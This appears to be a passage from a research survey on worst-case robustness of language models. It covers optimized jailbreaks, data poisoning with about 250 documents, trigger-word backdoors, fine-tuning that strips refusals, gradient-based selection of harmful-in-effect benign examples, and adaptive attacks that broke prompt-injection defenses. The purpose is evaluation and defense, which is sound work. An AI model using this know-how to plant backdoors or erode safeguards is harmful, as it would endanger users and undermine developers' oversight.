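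The bell-curve example gives a rough idea of how much further optimization can reach than random tries. The best of ten thousand random tries typically moves the score about 4 standard deviations toward compliance. With a linear score in 4,096 dimensions, a push of the same length in the best direction moves it 64 standard deviations. A model that complies at 10 standard deviations and one that complies at 100 would both pass any feasible random test, but only the second would withstand the best push. Because text is made of discrete tokens, an optimized prompt may fall well short of that limit. How far short depends on the search and can't be measured with random tries.

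Feng and colleagues compared random surface changes with prompts from a model trained to write attacks, allowing 1,000 tries at each request. According to one judge, the random changes succeeded on 88.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 88.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, so the two models looked about equally robust. The trained attacker succeeded on 72.2% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 99.3% to Llama-3.1-8B. It had trained against an earlier Llama model, which probably explains its higher success rate on Llama. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that similar results under random variation don't imply similar results under an optimized attack.

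The two kinds of search can also be combined. When Hughes and colleagues added an optimized opening to the prompt and varied the rest at random, success rates rose by up to 35 percentage points. This increase could not have been predicted from a growth curve measured without the opening, because the opening changes each request's chance of failure before the random tries begin.

Optimizing prompts can lead to overestimates or underestimates of risk in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that optimization can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and that it can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck. Importance sampling can correct the overestimate by weighting an optimized prompt by its probability in ordinary use, which may be practically zero. That weight is right for estimating accidental failures among users who have never seen the prompt. Once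 someone publishes the prompt, others can copy it, so its earlier rarity no longer limits how often the model fails.

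## Training data: random errors and chosen examples

Unlike a harmful prompt, which affects one conversation, a change to the training data can affect every reply a model later gives. How much harm it does depends heavily on whether the change is random or deliberate. Networks can learn well from data in which almost nine labels in ten are wrong, provided the errors are random. But an attacker can plant a hidden behavior in a model that trains on 260 billion tokens by adding 250 documents written for that purpose.

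### The influence of one example

The simplest change to a dataset is to leave some examples out. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give each of the *N* examples a weight, which is 1 if the analyst uses the example and 0 if not. (These have nothing to do with a network's weights.) Any result that the analyst computes, such as an average or a ranking score, is then a function φ of *N* numbers. Its gradient at the full dataset lists the influence of each example:

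$$\psi_n = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial w_n}.$$

Dropping a small set *S* of examples changes the result by about

$$-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n .$$

This is the linear case again, with one dimension per example. For the estimates that Broderick and colleagues study, the influences add up to zero, so dropping examples at random has no effect on average. Let σ/*N* be the standard deviation of the influences, which shrinks as *N* grows because each example counts for less in a larger dataset. If *k* random examples go, their influences partly cancel, while the *k* examples that pull hardest in one direction all add up:

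$$\text{typical random shift} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{N}, \qquad \text{worst shift} = \frac{\sigma\,k\,m}{N}.$$

Here *m* is the average size of the *k* most extreme influences, in standard deviations.

Suppose there are 100,000 examples, σ is 1, and the influences follow a bell curve. The top 0.1% of a bell curve averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so *m* is 3.37 for *k* = 100. Dropping 100 random examples typically shifts the result by 0.0001, and dropping the 100 most influential shifts it by 0.0034, about 34 times as much. A factor of 10 arises because the effects add up instead of partly cancelling, and the remaining factor of 3.4 arises because the chosen examples are extreme.

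With 100,000 dimensions, the linear case would give a ratio of √*d* = 316. The ratio here is smaller because the analyst can only keep or drop whole examples. An analyst who could adjust every example's weight slightly, changing the weights by the same total length, would reach 316.

More data makes the random shift negligible but leaves the worst one where it was, as long as the dropped share stays the same.

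| Examples | 0.1% dropped at random | Most influential 0.1% dropped | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.0034 | 0.00032 |

### Why resampling misses influential examples

Analysts usually report the last column. The standard error estimates how much a result would vary between datasets drawn at random from the same population. One way to compute it is the bootstrap, which draws *N* examples from the dataset with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats the process many times.

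Each bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, far more than 0.1%, but the omitted examples are random. The chance that one resample omits all 100 of the most influential examples is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. With 100,000 examples, the standard error happens to be about as large as the worst shift from dropping 0.1% of them, so an analyst who allowed for the standard error would also allow for that shift. With 10 million examples, the worst shift is more than ten standard errors, so a result five standard errors above zero would look secure even though dropping 0.1% of the data could make it negative.

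Testing every possible set of examples is impractical, since even choosing 4 out of 400 would mean repeating the analysis more than a billion times. Broderick and colleagues compute the influence of every example once, drop the most influential ones, and rerun the analysis without them. If the result changes, the rerun confirms that removing those examples is enough to change it. Some other set might still change the result if this one doesn't, because the influences are only a linear approximation.

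They applied this method to a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The original analysis estimated that access to the loans lowered business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dropping one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Dropping 15 households had a more important effect, producing a statistically significant gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55. Other economic results held up even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

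### Two votes in 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, applied the same method to chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, turns the votes into a score θ for each chatbot, such that

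$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}} .$$

Each vote pulls on the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was, so upsets matter most. If a strong model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

Dropping two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The table compares the effects of dropping chosen votes and random ones. Its last column shows the results of 100 trials, each of which dropped a random 1% of the votes.

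| Ranking | Votes | Chosen votes that changed the leader | Random trials with the same leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 77 of 100 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 100 of 100 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 100 of 100 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 100 of 100 |

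The second row shows the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness more clearly than the first, which is the most quoted. In the second row, dropping about 500 random votes never changed the leader, but dropping nine chosen votes did. In the first row, random deletions changed the leader 23 times in 100, so the top two models were practically tied, and any method would have shown that their order was unreliable.

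Chatbot Arena also publishes a bootstrap-based ranking, in which models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. This handles near-ties and made the human ranking harder to change, but dropping 29 votes still put another model in first place. MT-bench's ranking was the most robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions.

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score replies when a language model learns from human preferences. Huang and colleagues tested only rankings, so it is an open question whether a few votes could also change a trained model's behavior.

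### Random labels cancel out

Errors in training labels often do surprisingly little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labeled copies for every correctly labeled image. At the highest level of noise, their best network classified 91% of test images correctly. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

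This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. Out of 101 labels for images of a given digit, one is correct by design, and the other 100 are spread evenly over all ten digits. On average, the right digit therefore gets 11 labels and each wrong digit gets 10. The errors roughly cancel because they are split among nine wrong digits, so the network learns from the small surplus of correct labels.

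*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong label. It proves that with *K* classes and enough data, suitable networks can still approach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten digits, the limit is 90%. The noisiest dataset in the 2017 experiments was just below this, with 90 wrong labels in 101, or 89%.

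Tolerance of random label errors depends on having enough data. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The networks also performed well when errors favored particular wrong digits, as long as the right digit was at least slightly more common than any other label.

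They state that they assume a random process produces the errors, not an adversary. An adversary wouldn't spread the errors evenly. It could make a network confuse one digit with another by giving slightly more than half of the images of that digit the same wrong label, which is about 5% of a dataset with ten equally common digits. An adversary could be even more efficient by placing errors where there are no correct examples to outweigh them.

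### About 250 poisoned documents

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make a model misbehave. Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Researchers had usually assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more examples.

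Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which researchers can measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

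The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers count a rise of 50 in perplexity after the trigger as a success, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the data in both models, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

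Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with other behaviors. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the data did. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

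### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

The influence calculation seems to imply the opposite. Each example's influence shrinks as 1/*N*, so a fixed number of examples should matter less in a larger dataset. A likely explanation is that clean documents barely affect what a model does after the trigger.

A very simple model could predict the next word from a table of what followed each phrase in training. If the trigger appeared only in 250 poisoned documents, gibberish would follow it 100% of the time, whether the model trained on a billion tokens of clean text or a trillion. If the trigger were a common phrase that also appeared a million times in clean text, gibberish would follow it only 0.025% of the time. Random label errors are like the common phrase, because each error competes with correct labels for similar images. Real networks also generalize from clean text to unfamiliar phrases,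 so clean data must make a backdoor somewhat harder to install, which may be why 100 documents were too few to install one.

A percentage is therefore a misleading measure of how hard the attack is. For the largest model in the study, a budget of 0.1% would allow about 155,000 documents, about 600 times as many as the attack needed. An evaluator who found that amount unrealistic might conclude that large models are safe. The number of documents is a better measure of the attacker's effort. By that measure, the attack gets no harder as datasets grow, and larger datasets offer more places to insert a document.

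The natural unit for random corruption is still the share of the data corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much random corruption raises a model's perplexity on clean text and fits the increase to a power of the corrupted share. The exponent depends on the model's size and on how long it has trained, so the same percentage doesn't do the same damage to every model.

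In their 2025 study, Souly and colleagues didn't test the most important practical question, which is whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complex behaviors may take more documents.

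Two follow-ups differ on how model size affects poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the backdoor's success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. The backdoor made the model produce one fixed string, so the result may not extend to behavior that adapts to the situation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments inserted into public discussions could make models favor one name over another. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million weights chose the favored name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model, and 7.4 points more often after instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect after instruction training, with under 15% remaining at 1.3 billion weights compared with about 40% at 65 million.

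That second attack has no trigger and competes with ordinary text about the same names, so it is closer to the common phrase in the example. Because the experiments also fixed the share of poisoned tokens, they can't show how many comments an attacker would need as the dataset grows.

### Fine-tuning on harmful and ordinary data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the person who supplies one often chooses every example. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared fine-tuning on a few harmful examples with fine-tuning on all of Alpaca and on a similar dataset, Dolly. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-4, as judge, gave the highest harmfulness score.

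| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary data did damage even with no attacker involved, but ten chosen examples did several times as much as an entire ordinary dataset. The chosen examples don't have to contain harmful content. Ten examples that trained the models to take on an obedient persona raised the harmfulness rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72.1% for Llama-2, and none of the moderation systems that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them.

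A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally worsened the damage from training on Alpaca. Adding examples of refusals reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training on Alpaca fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 such examples, and to 22.1% with 1,000.

### Choosing among harmless examples

An ordinary dataset contains examples that do far more damage than the rest. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for them with a version of the influence calculation. One training step on an example moves the network's weights against that example's gradient. If η is the size of the step, the loss on a harmful reply falls by about

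$$\eta\; g_{\text{example}}\cdot g_{\text{harmful}},$$

so a harmless example whose gradient resembles that of harmful ones pushes the model toward compliance. They also tried a cheaper measure, the similarity of the model's internal activations on the two kinds of example. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on different selections from Alpaca, after removing anything with explicitly harmful content, and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

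| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 Alpaca examples ranked least harmful | 3.8% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient | 66.5% |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by activations | 71.0% |

Attack success ranged from 4% to 71% depending on which examples were selected, even with the same source, number of examples and training settings. Someone who fine-tuned on a few random samples would have seen only the milder damage. Training on the selected examples did about as much damage as training on openly harmful ones. It did slightly more by the AI judge's scores, but the share of replies without refusal phrases was nearly the same for both, at about 95%. The full dataset is harder to compare because the researchers trained on it with different settings.

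Even 71% is only a lower bound on what the worst 100 examples could do, because the influence formula describes a single step at the start of training, and fine-tuning changes direction in weight space after that. The approximation can fail badly. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, the bottom 100 did more damage than the top 100 (53.1% against 46.6%). The ranking worked properly once they also considered the gradients of safe replies to the same harmful requests.

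Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. Training on a random sample of math questions from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 56.3%, and training on a random sample of lists gave 39.4%. Rewriting the answers in an ordinary random sample as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format of an answer can matter even when the topic stays the same. This may be because a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, and training on lists teaches the model to begin differently.

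Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also worked better than random ones on other models. On Llama-3-8B, they raised attack success to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. On Gemma-7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. An attacker could therefore choose examples with an open model and use them on another model whose gradients are secret.

### Newer models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026; not the group that tested paraphrases) repeated the experiments with ordinary data on eight newer models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They fine-tuned 138 copies of these models on harmless datasets, and 84 of the copies complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before.

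In their main experiments, they trained seven of the models with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each dataset, three times with different random seeds. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 and on a set of coding instructions in 15. The median increase in compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for the coding instructions. Training all the weights of two models weakened refusals more than LoRA did, leaving compliance between 41% and 84%.

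Fine-tuning on math and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, which conflicts with an earlier finding about math. He and colleagues had also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured an attack success rate of 41%. In the newer experiments, the same dataset weakened refusals in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. The models and training settings both differ, so it is unclear which explains the change. Either way, a fixed list of risky formats would be a poor way to screen data.

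Even the average-case result varies with the random seed. Runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs fell above the 10-point threshold and others below it. One fine-tuning run is therefore not enough to show that a dataset is safe for a model.

Cao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier, fitted to each model's activations before fine-tuning, could still separate harmful from harmless requests afterward, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful but acted on that information less often.

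In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also report that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, while harmless examples built to cause damage did much more.

The content of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect, so a developer has to test the fine-tuned model. Testing with standard requests can reveal a general loss of refusals but can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained three trigger words and 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. The model gave harmful replies to 4.2% of their test requests, and to 63.3% when they added the trigger words to the same requests.

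## What a worst-case test can and cannot show

An evaluator who didn't know the trigger words for the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to search for them, and the model would look safe if the search missed them. Any worst-case test measures only the worst perturbation that a search happened to find. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, place the true worst case between two other values. In the notation used here,

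$$W_{\text{found}}(B)\;\le\;W(B)\;\le\;W_{\text{certified}}(B).$$

The worst-case damage is at least the most that any attack has done so far, and at most any limit that someone has proved, for example with randomized smoothing. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most practical networks. For language models the proved limits are usually too loose to help, which leaves only the lower bound from attacks.

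A worst-case search that succeeds proves that a failure exists, provided the reply it found really is harmful. If it finds nothing, there may still be failures it missed. A random test that finds nothing is more informative, because a long run of random draws without a failure limits how high the failure rate can be. An unsuccessful search gives no such limit, because its steps weren't drawn from any distribution.

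### Defenses that fell to adapted attacks

Research on image classifiers produced many defenses that looked strong only because the search for failures was weak. Schwinn and colleagues report that adapted attacks later bypassed more than 50 published defenses. Often the attackers used standard methods that already existed when the defense came out. Many of these defenses had made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a step that can't be differentiated. That stops a gradient search without removing any of the failures. Attackers broke most of these defenses by averaging the gradient over the randomness or replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation.

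Image researchers can check an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the picture. The attack can then replace the whole picture, so if it still fails, it must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check works poorly for language models, because automated attacks often fail against undefended models even with no limit on the prompt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Some of these defenses target jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defenses that rearrange or mark up the prompt, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adapted ones more than 95%.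 Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, adapted attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that screen for suspicious text let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

Even these higher rates are lower limits. One defense, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about its design and 95% of the time against one who knew about it. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them. An evaluator who ran only the automated search would have counted nearly a third of those cases as safe. An evaluation can at most, in Nasr and colleagues' words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

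A modest increase in the attacker's effort can change the result of an evaluation. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared defenses under a fixed set of prompts and under an adaptive attacker allowed ten attempts. Attack success was 8 to 40 percentage points higher under the adaptive attacker, and on one of the two models the ranking of two defenses reversed. The paper's own combination of defenses still failed on up to 45% of the harmful behaviors tested. Some of the increase probably comes from repetition alone, since repeated sampling finds failures even when the attacker doesn't adapt.

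### When every model fails

The opposite complaint is that a strong enough search finds a failure in every model, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between them. This happened with the worst-case direction in weight space, where every model collapsed at the smallest step plotted.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with more realistic attacks. It applied nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to weights or activations, to 21 open models, five of which had added defenses. For each model and attack, it ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights all scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

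The limit on lost knowledge keeps the worst case meaningful. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B complied readily, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its help might not have been worth much. A defense can also improve the harmfulness score while reducing the model's knowledge. A defense called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original.

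Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against this attack, a defense called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every defended version scored at least 0.82. A reader who saw only the maximum scores would miss Booster's large effect on Qwen3-8B under the weaker attack.

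A similar pattern appears with prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models. The strongest attack, an adaptive search, had success rates of 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, while a weaker one, a single attempt at persuasion, had rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. The models differed much more under the weaker attack.

### Measuring what failure costs

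An evaluator can keep the strong search and record how much effort it took. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of harmful requests on which an attacker has succeeded after an average effort of *c* per request. Effort can be measured in queries, training examples, training steps, computation or money. Plotting *R* against *c* shows how the attacker's success rate rises with effort, and the effort at which *R* reaches one half is a convenient summary.

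Suppose attackers break half of the requests to model A by spending $10 on each, and every further $10 per request breaks half of those that remain. For model B, suppose each of these steps takes $1,000 per request.

| Spent per request | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.7% | 0.07% |
| $10 | 50% | 0.7% |
| $100 | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

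In a test with a budget of $10,000, both models would fail almost completely, while in a test with a budget of $100, A would look useless and B fairly safe. Only the whole curve of failure rate against budget shows that B costs a hundred times as much to break as A.

How much protection that factor of a hundred adds depends on the starting cost. Raising the cost of an attack from 20 cents to $20 deters almost nobody. It also depends on whether attackers have to pay for each harmful reply. If they do, and each one costs $1,000, B is much safer than A against anyone who wants many of them. But if one person can spend $1,000 on fine-tuning and then publish the altered weights, everyone else gets them for free.

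*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves in computing operations for three kinds of jailbreak, allowing up to ten steps per request. The table shows how many trillions of operations were needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests.

| Model | Prepared templates | Rewriting by another model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
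| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The last row is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which made it harder to break by rewriting but easier to break by gradient search. For both versions, the templates need the smallest budget, so an attacker who can choose will use them, and the extra training raised the budget they need by only 16%. The curves for rewriting also cross, with the original model more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained model more robust at larger ones.

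Most of the 20-fold difference between the two Qwen2.5 models under gradient search comes from model size, not resistance. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, and the computation for each query grows in proportion. An attacker who runs the model must supply the extra computation, while one who uses a commercial service pays by the query. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, therefore records queries, elapsed time and computation together. It also separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample replies to it, which is useful because an attacker may be able to reuse a prompt after finding it once.

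Measuring a full curve takes many tries, so Feng and colleagues propose forecasting the number needed to reach a chosen success rate. Suppose attacks succeed on half of the requests to each of two models within 100 tries. Under their formula, reaching 90% takes about 1,500 tries for a model whose exponent α is 0.6 and about 21,000 for one whose exponent is 0.3.

Cost curves are one-sided too. They show what failure costs with the attacks tried so far, and a better attack can only lower that figure. For fine-tuning, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance accordingly, as the fastest time to failure over a whole family of attacks:

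$$\tau(\theta)=\min_{A}\;\min\{t : L(\theta^{A}_{t})\le\epsilon\}.$$

Here θ<sup>*A*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is the model after *t* training steps of attack *A*, *L* is its loss on the attacker's data, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful.

In a re-test, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data was fine-tuned on biology questions for 293 steps. It then answered 58.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered model, so the filtering seemed to slow the attacker down. However, the same function can be written with many different sets of weights, and some train faster than others. When the filtered model was rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model the opposite way made it train more slowly than the filtered one.

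Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their results show that the number of steps under one attack is an unreliable measure, but the stronger conclusion needs more evidence. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered one, with only three runs of each. The comparison also uses a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered model in its original form, although by their own definition both should be in their fastest form.

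*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of defenses often say their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best defenses hold for only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards against fine-tuning leave harmful knowledge in the model, where methods that need no gradients can reach it.

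### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn and colleagues argue that robustness research on language models needs simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. Their main complaint is that current tests mix what a model should refuse with whether it keeps refusing under attack. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models then get poor robustness scores for behavior that no attack caused.

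Automated judges add to the difficulty. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing, and a commercial judge can change between studies. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of its seven models depended on how the researchers judged success.

Their remedy is to study narrow problems with clear answers. A test could ask only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which is easy to detect. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input, and then see whether an attack can extract the key. Because they planted this failure, they know that any search that doesn't find it has missed something. Planted failures therefore let researchers measure how much a search misses, which an ordinary worst-case test can't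 do. However, a search that finds planted failures may still miss natural ones.

They also set out objections to their own position. Real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, and progress on a simplified task could create false confidence. People discovered that many leading models would comply with harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks on well-defined problems had not revealed. Models also change so quickly that results on simple tasks may soon be obsolete.

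They thought that large-scale re-testing of published defenses was unlikely for language models, because it would cost too much and few researchers would have the incentive. Nasr and colleagues published such a re-test eight months later. But that team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the concern that academics lack the resources may still be right.

### Tampering as an upper estimate for prompts

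A search over prompts gives a lower bound on the worst behavior that prompts can cause. To estimate an upper bound, an evaluator can give the search more power than a user has. A prompt affects a model's later layers only through the activations it produces, so a search that could set those activations freely could in principle reproduce the effect of any prompt. The true worst case over activations is therefore at least as bad as the true worst case over prompts. This reasoning doesn't apply to a few steps of fine-tuning, and a real search may miss the worst case over either prompts or activations, so researchers have to test whether the estimate is really an upper bound.

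In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering, then used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge came back.

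The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Because of the five exceptions, fine-tuning gives a useful cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can recover, but not a bound. On the original Llama model, before any unlearning, prompts did slightly better than tampering, at 75% against 71%.

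The estimate can also be far too high. The unlearning method that Che and colleagues rated best cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The true worst case for prompts could be anywhere between 28% and 66%, or higher. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, but that is unlikely to explain much here because the attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

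Two milder forms of tampering, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on ordinary text, recovered less knowledge. But the models they affected most tended to be the ones that prompt attacks affected most, including the held-out attack. Mild tampering was therefore better for ranking models, although harsh tampering gave the more cautious estimate. These results come from one family of models, and the researchers caution that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms.

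### Malicious fine-tuning before a release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, tampering is itself one of the risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as the company could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

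Further training easily brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero without harming its abilities. If the researchers had measured only refusals, it would have failed like every other open model. They instead assumed the refusals would be removed and asked how capable the model could become in biology and cybersecurity, compared with what people could already get elsewhere.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four outside tests, the fine-tuned model's average was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points above that of an existing open model, DeepSeek R1, with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model solved none of the simulated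 network exercises without hints. These results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

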